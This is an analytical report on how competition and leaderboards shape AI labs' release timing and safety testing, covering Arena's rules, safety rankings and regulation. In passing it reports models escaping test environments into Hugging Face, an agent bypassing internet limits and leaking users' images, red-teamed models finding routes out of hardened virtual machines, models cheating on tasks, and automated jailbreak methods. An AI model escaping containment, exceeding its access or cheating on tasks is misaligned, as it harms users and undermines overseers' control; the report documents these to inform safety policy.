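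Testing before internal use has also grown. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a new alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI did this while facing strong rivals, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview. Both cases involved hacking, a danger that a developer can demonstrate and that could quickly embarrass it, so they are weaker evidence about slower or less visible risks.

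### Which motive the reports name

None of these accounts attributes shorter tests to a place on a public leaderboard. The Washington Post's sources cited a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Kahn and colleagues' sources cited Google's conference for GPT-4o and investors for o1. The Financial Times report was about keeping up with competitors, and the lawsuits allege a race for market dominance.

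The date of GPT-4o's launch suggests that leaderboards had little influence on the timing. Launching on 13 May, the day before a rival's event, made sense for a company that wanted to be first in the news, but it would not have changed the model's Arena score. The account of o1 better fits a motive of commercial leadership, since Altman reportedly wanted to impress investors during a funding round. Leaderboards could still have played an indirect part, because a company can use rankings to show investors that its model is more capable than its competitors' models.

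The sources do not mention leaderboards, but that is only modest evidence that leaderboards played no part. Many of the accounts focus on safety staff, who would know their deadline better than the reasons for it. Journalists may also have asked about Google but not about Arena. Meta's special Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest sign that a developer valued its rank, but none of the insiders quoted about it said Meta had shortened its safety tests.

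## How companies cite rivals when they set release dates and safety rules

Executives usually chose the launch dates, not the employees who described hurried tests. Several executives have named a rival when explaining why they released a model sooner or loosened a safety rule. These statements are more direct evidence of a company's reasons than any release record, but executives may mention or deny competition for reasons unrelated to why the company acted.

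### Altman's reply to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention with R1, a model that performed well for its price. According to The Hill, Altman praised R1 on X on 27 January, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases."

Few executives have said so plainly that a rival changed their release schedule. But Altman didn't name the releases or give their original dates, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them moved. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* links the remark to o3, a model OpenAI had already unveiled. If BGR is right, R1 could have affected o3's release date but not OpenAI's decision to build it.

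The remark was also useful to Altman. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for the American AI industry, and promising earlier and better models would reassure customers and investors whether or not any release date changed. Altman mentioned R1's price but not its leaderboard rank, so the post fits a commercial motive better than a desire to rank higher.

### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

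Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that he called it "a critical time for ChatGPT" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve the chatbot. Google had used the same phrase, "code red", three years earlier, when ChatGPT threatened its search business.

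One of Bloomberg's own sources says in *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, without specifying which fixes should come first. The memo is better evidence than the post about DeepSeek because Altman was addressing the people who had to carry out the order, and because postponing advertising delayed income.

The phrases quoted from the memo concern the product, not a benchmark. The connection to rankings comes from other people's accounts. Qi describes the code red as a response to Gemini surpassing ChatGPT on key benchmarks. A news report, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, notes that Gemini 3 led most of Arena's boards, but connects the memo to falling ChatGPT traffic and fear of losing consumers to Google. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's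 'Code Red' Alert* cites OpenAI's own estimate that ChatGPT handled about 70% of the world's AI assistant activity. With that share, OpenAI had a lot to lose if users left, whatever the leaderboards showed. But rankings may have been one way users heard that Gemini had improved, so the commercial and leaderboard motives are hard to separate here.

TMTPost also relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to December 9 to close the gap with Gemini 3. The model came out on December 11, at most 20 days earlier than it would have under the original December plan. Some employees reportedly asked for a later date so they could improve the model, but the report does not connect their request with safety tests.

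OpenAI's executives described the episode differently. Two days before the launch, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, presented the code red as a way to speed up improvement in a few chosen areas, Fortune (2025) reported. On launch day, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). Simo was surely right about the model, since the ten days between the memo and the launch were too short to train one. But Google's success could still have changed the release date. A release plan from before 18 November would show whether it did, and a list of the tests OpenAI had scheduled for the rest of December would show whether it skipped any safety work by launching earlier.

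### OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards

A rival can also affect the rules a company sets for itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability, such as one that gives novices real help in making known biological weapons, needs strong safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

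The framework then allows an exception. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

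OpenAI says the last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It justifies the exception by arguing that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal refused by one model can turn to another. The exception also covers misalignment, where the argument is much weaker. If a rival's model might attack computers on its own initiative, a second model with the same tendency is no safer as a result, and the world then has two dangerous systems.

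The third condition sets a minimum for safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful company. Suppose someone could score safeguards from 0 to 100. If OpenAI requires 90 and a rival releases a comparable model at 60, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 61. If every developer had the same clause and a newcomer released a model at 20, all of them could drop to 21. The first condition should prevent this, but each company would judge only the risk it adds itself, and several small increases could add up to a large one.

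OpenAI's leaders would also have a stake in the decision they were making. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. An internal safety group advises but cannot block a launch, although OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

When OpenAI's safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. This less noticed provision may matter more in practice than the exception, because it is part of the ordinary review and OpenAI does not require itself to announce its use. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore help a model pass the review without OpenAI using the exception or meeting its three conditions.

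OpenAI's blog post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarised the exception for rivals' behaviour with the words "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of that line included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. Critics had reason to worry about the incentive even if OpenAI never uses the exception, because its existence gives competitors less reason to expect OpenAI to hold back.

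Companies also draw on their rivals' precautions. In its footnotes, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping it choose which dangers to track, and notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI also changes its testing for reasons other than its rivals' actions. It says it relies more on automated tests because it releases models more often, which it attributes to advances in reasoning methods.

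In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on legal requirements, it called the framework the foundation of its approach. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it applied the framework's Critical threshold to a model, Astra, for the first time. By then it had said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explained that OpenAI was still working on a framework for deciding when training may continue. The exception for rivals was therefore still part of OpenAI's rules when Astra reached the highest danger level, though the rewrite may remove it.

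### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and removed what Qi calls its flagship commitment. Anthropic had promised to stop building larger models, or to hold back new ones, if its precautions fell behind what the models could do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs continued to advance.

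OpenAI's exception requires evidence that a particular rival has acted carelessly. Anthropic loosened its rule because it expected rivals in general to keep going, and no later event could show that this condition had not been met. But Anthropic changed its rule openly and in advance, which is more honest than leaving in place a promise it did not expect to honour.

Kaplan's argument is partly right. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab still reduces catastrophic risk, but only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. The argument also assumes that the main danger comes from the overall state of the technology. If the danger comes from one company's model, for instance because it breaks out of its test environment, pausing that model helps whatever other companies do.

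Many employees share Kaplan's view of competition. In July 2026 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking for help in slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledge no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The prisoner's dilemma is a puzzle in game theory in which two players each do best by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The letter is useful evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but it is not fully independent of their employers, because Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

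### Companies that held back anyway

Less than two months after Anthropic gave up its commitment, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although its framework did not require it to. With the written promise gone, such restraint depended on the company's judgement in each case.

OpenAI then slowed down several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a pause in staff access to a model built for long tasks. Limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI used these failures to design new tests. The same month, it disclosed that models under test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

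Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. The company said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, gives the most detailed account of what the company gave up by slowing down. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%. With a fixed supply of chips,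 that work would shrink by about a sixth.

Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. A second pause, of training and testing on its most capable models, followed further incidents and ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechCrunch reported that in one incident, an agent doing search tasks bypassed the limits on its internet access and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) relayed the report in Chinese.

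The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly half of OpenAI's average interval between major launches in the year to May 2026. Other work continued, so the pauses may have delayed a release by less than that. Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first warning. In November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked in the top two on the Artificial Analysis index, so any competitive disadvantage was too small or too brief to push OpenAI out of the top two.

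These pauses are evidence against the claim that competitive pressure always overrides caution. In August OpenAI stopped valuable work while a strong rival carried on, partly because of a rule it wrote before the company knew which model would trigger it. The pauses also produced safety work that outsiders can read about. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new containment. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines.

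But OpenAI had other reasons to pause. It had just suffered an embarrassing breach. Senior safety staff had left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Companies compete for researchers as well as customers, and caution can help them attract and keep researchers. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, around the time of a staff meeting where Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rivals. A pause in training costs a company less if it can use the idle chips to serve paying customers.

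Keeping a model internal is also a limited restraint. The developer gives up sales and a place on Arena, but its staff can still use the model for research and to help build the next one. It also doesn't fully protect the public, since the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

### Whether a leader can afford to wait

In theory, a developer well ahead of its rivals loses little by spending another day on tests, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm is also the one whose caution reduces the danger. For a rough comparison, the table shows where each company's best released model stood at the time of the decisions described above, using Epoch AI's index for the first three rows and the Artificial Analysis index for August.

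| Date | Company | Position | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Behind Google | Reportedly brought GPT-5.2 forward |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Behind OpenAI | Dropped its commitment to pause |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Behind OpenAI | Withheld Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Behind Anthropic | Paused some training |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Ahead | Said it had no need to pause |

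The first two rows fit the idea that companies trailing their rivals cannot exercise restraint, and the other three do not. Axios reports that in the last case, Anthropic argued in a 186-page document that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. That judgement may have been technically sound, so it does not show that Anthropic was less careful. Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks and said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to 凤凰网.

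Public rankings may be the wrong measure, because they leave out unreleased models. Anthropic had Mythos Preview when it chose to wait, and OpenAI had Astra, so each may have believed it was privately ahead. But both models were also unusually good at hacking, and a large jump in ability gives a company both a lead and a reason for caution. Five decisions are too few to tell which of these explains the companies' choices. A better test would be a company that has a dangerous model and knows a rival has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's exception covers exactly this situation.

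Leading the market does not seem to make companies much more patient either. OpenAI declared an emergency in December 2025 even though it had by far the most popular assistant. A company with a large market share has more customers to lose, so it may react more strongly to a rival's success than a smaller company would.

### Reasons that suit the speaker

Companies have reason to blame competition for some decisions and play it down for others. A company that has loosened a safety rule looks better if rivals forced it to, but admitting that rivals rushed an early launch invites questions about its tests. OpenAI both stressed and played down competitive pressure within ten days in December 2025. Altman told staff that the company was at a critical point, and Simo told reporters that the new model was not a direct result of his alarm. Both statements may be true, though each suited its audience.

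A company that holds back also has a reason to stress competition. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They were arguing for limits that would also bind their rivals, and a large competitive loss strengthened that argument. Their post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also credited competition with driving progress and giving people choice. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, so investors were also an audience.

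The code red memo is fairly strong evidence that Google's success changed OpenAI's priorities, because it was internal and involved a sacrifice. Kaplan's explanation is weaker evidence of cause, because he was defending a decision Anthropic had already made. Altman's post about DeepSeek is the weakest of the three, because it required no sacrifice and named no dates.

Citing a rival to justify a decision can also influence later decisions. If a company's rules let it lower its own requirements because of a rival's conduct, staff who want an earlier launch have an approved argument, and colleagues who want more tests must show why it does not apply. This could happen even if the company included that rule only to reassure investors or answer critics.

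## Changing how leaderboards work

Leaderboard operators choose which models to list, which scores to publish and how to run the tests. They cannot control how much customers and investors reward a high rank, as Chen, Zhang and Hardt point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026).

### Five recommendations and Arena's current rules

Singh and colleagues ended their 2025 audit with five recommendations for Arena. The table compares them with Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026.

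| Recommendation | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Only the developer sees a private variant's score, and it may withdraw the variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models, such as the bottom 30% of each | No quotas |
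| Choose the pairs of models whose contests would most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading ones may appear more |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has fully adopted only the last recommendation. The audit found that Arena removed 205 of 243 public models without telling their developers, while its official list named 47. Retirements affect the ranking because the Bradley–Terry method uses shared opponents to link models that were never compared directly, and each retirement removes some of those links. The public list dates from 15 June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules. The audit came less than two months earlier and may well have prompted the list.

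Developers can still choose the best of several private variants. Arena now marks the released model's score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. Those votes should reduce the part of the score that came from luck, but Arena does not define "enough" or promise to discard the votes from private testing. Hays and colleagues note that luck in private testing stops helping a developer only if the public ranking uses none of those earlier votes.

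The preliminary label matters most at launch, when the score is based on the fewest votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes, though it usually collects more. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average, assuming that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes.

A limit on variants would also reduce the real gain from choosing among many. In the earlier example, picking the best of 27 different versions brought a real gain of 36 points, while picking the best of three would bring 15. But the suggested limit covers only variants tested at the same time, so a developer could still try 27 in nine rounds.

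Publishing every score would let readers see that a model was the best of 27 and discount its score accordingly. It would also show rivals how good a developer's next model was. This knowledge makes close competitors less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but helps them restrain each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Arena has also acted to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 Maverick case, in which the ranked model was not the one customers could download. A developer that wants an early public score must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest.

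### A deadline that could hurry a release

Arena normally lists only models that are on general release. It makes an exception when a developer offers a new model early in Arena's chat service and publicly promises general access within two weeks of the score. If the developer misses the deadline, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Without such a rule, a company could hold first place for months with a model that few customers could use.

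The deadline could also put pressure on safety work. Suppose Arena publishes a model's score on 1 March, and on 10 March the developer's testers find a way to get dangerous help from the model. The developer can keep its place by releasing the flawed model by the 15 March deadline. If it misses the deadline to investigate further, or retrains the model in time but releases a different version from the one that earned the score, it loses its place until Arena collects new votes, and the broken promise or changed model attracts attention.

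A developer can avoid this by finishing its tests before it asks for an early score. It should do so anyway, since Arena's visitors can already use the model by then. Arena could remove the pressure by hiding the score until general release, but developers would lose the early headlines.

Nobody has shown that the deadline changed a release date. It may have influenced the timing of Gemini 4 Carbon's release in November 2026, but Google could have planned that date all along.

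Another rule could discourage a company from withdrawing a dangerous model. Developers must keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, up from two weeks under the older policy, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard. Removal would hurt the company much less than the lost sales, but an exception for safety problems would eliminate this penalty.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

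A developer can also benefit from luck without any private testing, by putting several copies of one model on the public leaderboard. Each copy gets its own votes, and so its own chance of a lucky score. If n developers have equally good models and one of them enters k copies, its chance of finishing first is

k / (k + n − 1).

With ten developers, entering five copies instead of one raises that chance from 10% to 36%.

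Hays and colleagues used Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 to simulate adding one extra copy of a model. The copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on boards such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average and many models had similar scores. The top models gained little because they had few places left to rise.

Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer ranks its own models. The leaderboard calculates scores from the votes as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

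Suppose a developer ranks its three models in the order A, B, C:

| Model | Score from votes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1490 | 1490 |
| B | 1505 | 1490 |
| C | 1480 | 1480 |

B scored higher than A, which contradicts the developer's order, so both receive A's lower score. C keeps its score because that score agrees with the order. A rival's model with 1500 points would trail B under Arena's current method but lead all three after the correction.

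Now suppose that A and B are copies of the same model, and by chance one scores 1505 and the other 1490. Under the present method, the developer always gets credit for 1505. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it must choose a favourite without knowing which copy will score higher. Its best corrected score is 1505 half the time and 1490 the other half, which averages to 1497.5, the same as a single copy would earn on average.

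If the models really differ and the developer ranks them correctly, the correction also makes the ranking more accurate. In the simulations, the method stayed more accurate than Arena's until developers had misordered about as many pairs of models as there were models on the board.

Developers might deliberately misreport how their own models rank. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one may care most about leading the open-weight list. If it ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model lowers the open one's score too, which gives the company a reason to rank the open model first. Correcting scores separately within each list solves this, but two models could then appear in opposite orders on different lists. Another version of the method ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to separate two models clearly.

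You-Rank-We-Rank does not address private testing, because Hays and colleagues assume that developers release every model they enter. A company that privately tries 27 versions and releases the best still keeps the part of its gain that reflects real quality. Developers could also enter copies one after another, ranking each above the last, until one gets a lucky score. A leaderboard could hardly forbid developers from ranking new models above old ones, since new models are usually better.

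You-Rank-We-Rank also would not prevent a developer from promoting one model by adding copies of another, if the developer ranked the copies below the model it wanted to promote. In Hays and colleagues' theory, a new competitor has little effect on existing models' ranks once there are enough votes, but real votes fit the theory less well. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), researchers added ten copies of whichever model would most help a chosen model's rank. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, though most rose by one to seven places.

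Leaderboards could also change how they weight wins. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, a 2026 paper by Kate Donahue and Manish Raghavan, shows that ranking models by ordinary win rate can push developers to build similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialise. Developers that specialise would compete less directly, which might ease the pressure for first place, but that depends on customers accepting several kinds of winner.

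### Tuning to the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on tasks like those in the test, without making the model much better at anything else. Chen and colleagues study this as a contest in which rewards depend on rank.

Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally create contests between developers with no stable outcome. Suppose one model scores 80 without special tuning and its rival scores 78. Each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $10 million more than second. The second developer can take the lead for slightly more than $2 million, which gives the leader a reason to tune its own model. The two outbid each other until overtaking would cost the second developer more than $10 million. The second developer then stops spending, so the leader no longer needs to spend either, and overtaking becomes cheap again.

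Their remedy is "tune-before-test", which Zhang and Hardt proposed with another colleague in 2025. The leaderboard trains every model on the same practice tasks before testing it, so further tuning by the developer adds little to its score. If each extra point then cost $6 million, gaining two points would cost $12 million, more than first place is worth. Neither developer would tune, and the more capable model would rank first.

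Chen and colleagues tried this on five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. After 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps of its own to change the order. The method would be harder to apply to the leading closed models, because the leaderboard would need their developers' permission to train them. Developers would also still be rewarded for ranking high. They might use the saved time for safety tests, but they could also use it to raise their rank by making their models more capable.

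Hidden test sets are easier to introduce. They stop developers from training on the exact questions, but not on similar ones. They don't remove luck either, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues point out in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). If many models are almost equally good, the one that happens to suit the chosen questions comes first, whether or not its developer has seen them. Outsiders also cannot check hidden questions for mistakes.

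### Ties between close models

Xu and colleagues suggest that leaderboards should group models whose ranks cannot be reliably separated. Their method ranks the models on repeated random samples of a benchmark's tasks and records how much each model's rank varies. Models whose likely ranks overlap go into the same tier.

On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, this put 13 of 173 entries in the top tier. The two joint leaders scored 79.2%, but Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated the leading score by 0.9 percentage points. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Developers may therefore have celebrated several records that a new set of similar tasks would have reversed.

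The 13 entries may not be equally good, and a larger benchmark might separate them. Xu and colleagues used fairly narrow ranges, covering 80% of each model's simulated places, and wider ranges would probably have put more entries in the top tier.

Ties would change developers' incentives as well as the leaderboard's accuracy. A developer well inside the top tier would gain nothing from another half point, so it could more easily spend an extra week on testing. But a developer just below the tier would gain much more from half a point than it does now. Nalebuff and Stiglitz's argument for requiring a clear winning margin supports ties, but developers near the edge of a tier would still be under pressure to raise their scores.

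Chen and colleagues' theory supports reducing the difference in reward between neighbouring places, because in their equations no developer would spend anything on tuning if every rank brought the same reward. They describe the effect the other way round, however, writing that sufficiently flat rewards keep developers trying to overtake one another. Ties make rewards flatter only if readers accept them. Arena already publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, but news stories still report the exact place.

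### Fixed reporting dates

A leaderboard could publish new results only on set dates, such as the first day of each month. A model launched a day before a rival would then appear on the list at the same time as the rival, unless a publication date fell between the two launches.

On average, though, a delay would still lose developers the same amount of time in the ranking. On a leaderboard that updates continuously, a developer who tests for five extra days loses five days in the ranking. With updates every 30 days, a five-day delay has about a one-in-six chance of making the developer miss the next update and lose 30 days, so the average loss is again five days. Most developers could finish their tests without losing any time, but a few would be much more tempted to cut them short. Developers also choose their launch dates, so many might aim for the last day before the deadline.

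Chen and colleagues' model gives no reason to expect less tuning under fixed dates, because all the developers in it already submit at the same time and the contest is still unstable. Fixed dates on one leaderboard would also have little effect while other sites test new models within days.

Fixed dates would work better if Arena listed only models whose system cards were already public. A late card would then delay a model's listing, which it does not do today. Developers could still publish a card with little in it, so Arena would have to specify the minimum contents, such as the date and length of each major test.

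### Ranking models on safety

Some organisations now rank models on safety instead. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched one such ranking on 29 July 2026 and described it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The ranking measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as an attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models.

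The four models differed widely in how much they cost to jailbreak. Developing an attack that worked in every area cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and developing one for hacking alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker with little expertise, and FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker could find many more ways to break the models.

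FAR.AI lists the least secure models first, because criminals who fail with one model can try another. This fits Nalebuff and Stiglitz's argument for penalising last place. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, made up of attacks that other developers' models already withstand. Every developer can meet a standard like this, so it rewards safety work without making companies compete for first place.

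In December, Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines five evaluations of dangers such as self-harm, child safety, hacking and weapons. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, but a model that refuses everything cannot get full marks. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety filters, because an attacker could remove them. The results show what an attacker would face, but an open model may score worse than it would in a product with filters.

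Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more kinds of behaviour. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs 17 benchmarks and keeps the questions private. They measure safeguards against misuse as well as how models behave while working for users, including how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Its results for three models from November 2026 include:

| Model | Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons that succeeded | The same for biological weapons | Tasks on which the model cheated |
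|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These percentages are for a single attempt, and attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would break Astra's chemical safeguards at least once about 76% of the time, and Neon's almost every time. Small gaps in the ranking can also be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing 1.4% from 2.3% would take about 3,500 independent attacks on each model.

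Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In the November contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would help if an organisation without ties to OpenAI repeated the tests on which OpenAI's models did well.

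None of these three rankings measures testing before launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer by having an independent panel grade companies' safety practices. Its July edition includes a section on companies' progress, but progress between editions would not show that the ranking caused it, because companies can improve for other reasons.

### Whether developers respond, and how they could cheat

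No published evidence yet shows that a developer delayed a launch or added tests because of its place on a safety ranking. Two of the rankings had existed for only days by early December 2026. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated on 8.0% of tasks, compared with 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which it dates six days earlier. Google could hardly have made that improvement in response to a tracker that appeared afterwards, and the two models may differ in size or purpose.

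FAR.AI could run a better test by repeating its July attacks on the next Grok and Gemini models. If their safeguards improved much more than those of similar models it hadn't ranked, the ranking would be a plausible cause. Even then, the developers might have fixed only the weaknesses that FAR.AI made public.

Such narrow fixes are the simplest way to game a safety rank. Four of the five evaluations in Artificial Analysis's index are public, so a developer could train its model to refuse the requests in them and close variants. To game FAR.AI's leaderboard, it could build a filter that recognises the toolkit's typical patterns, which would raise the measured cost of an attack without stopping other methods. FAR.AI withheld some attacks, perhaps partly for this reason.

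Developers could also apply the methods they have used on Arena to safety tests. A company could privately test ten versions of a model for safety and advertise only the best result, or turn on stricter filters while a ranking organisation was testing and relax them later. Repeating the tests at unannounced times, through ordinary customer accounts, would catch the temporary filters. Detecting the selective reporting would require the developer to disclose how many versions it had tested.

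## Changing the rules for release and testing

Leaderboard operators can change how developers earn a rank, but they cannot require anyone to test a model before launch. Governments can require this, and developers can commit to it through binding agreements with one another. The rules in force or under discussion in December 2026 set a minimum standard of testing for all developers, limit how quickly they may all release models, make failures cost more, or require developers to publish more about their tests.

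### A minimum that every developer must meet

A developer that tests for longer than its rivals risks losing its place in the ranking, and a shared minimum testing period reduces that risk. In the earlier example, two equal developers each spend 15 of their last 30 days on testing. If only one tested for 20 days, it would lose five days of tuning, worth 8.5 points, and its chance of finishing first would fall from 50% to about a third. If a law made both test for 20 days, each would lose 8.5 points and still have a 50% chance of finishing first.

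The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to test the most powerful general models, which it presumes to include any that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The tests must include attacking the model as a hostile user would, and developers must reduce the serious risks they find. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

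The 20 working days come from the code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself does not specify a number of testing days. The code also lets developers skip outside testing when a new model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. Developers that release a new version every few weeks could use that exception often.

The European rules could make testing more thorough, but they have less influence on how developers compete for rank, because a developer can launch a model in the United States, have it ranked and open European access later. Claude 3 Opus led Epoch AI's index while its web app was still unavailable in Europe.

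Federal officials in the United States already have a say in some releases, although no law requires their approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a new licensing bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In mid-2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview before general release. This arrangement gives the government time to test a model while few people can use it.

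How much a developer loses by offering only a preview depends on its motive. A company that wants to be first can still announce its model immediately, and one that wants revenue can still serve its most important customers. A company that wants a high place on Arena loses the most, because Arena normally lists only models on general release. A preview can also put pressure on the testers, since a company that has promised a model to its customers will want quick results.

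Three bills in Congress would put government oversight of releases into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

| Bill | Who would test models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
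| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No advanced model could come out without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would require companies to test a model before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before its system card came out, and a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered that use.

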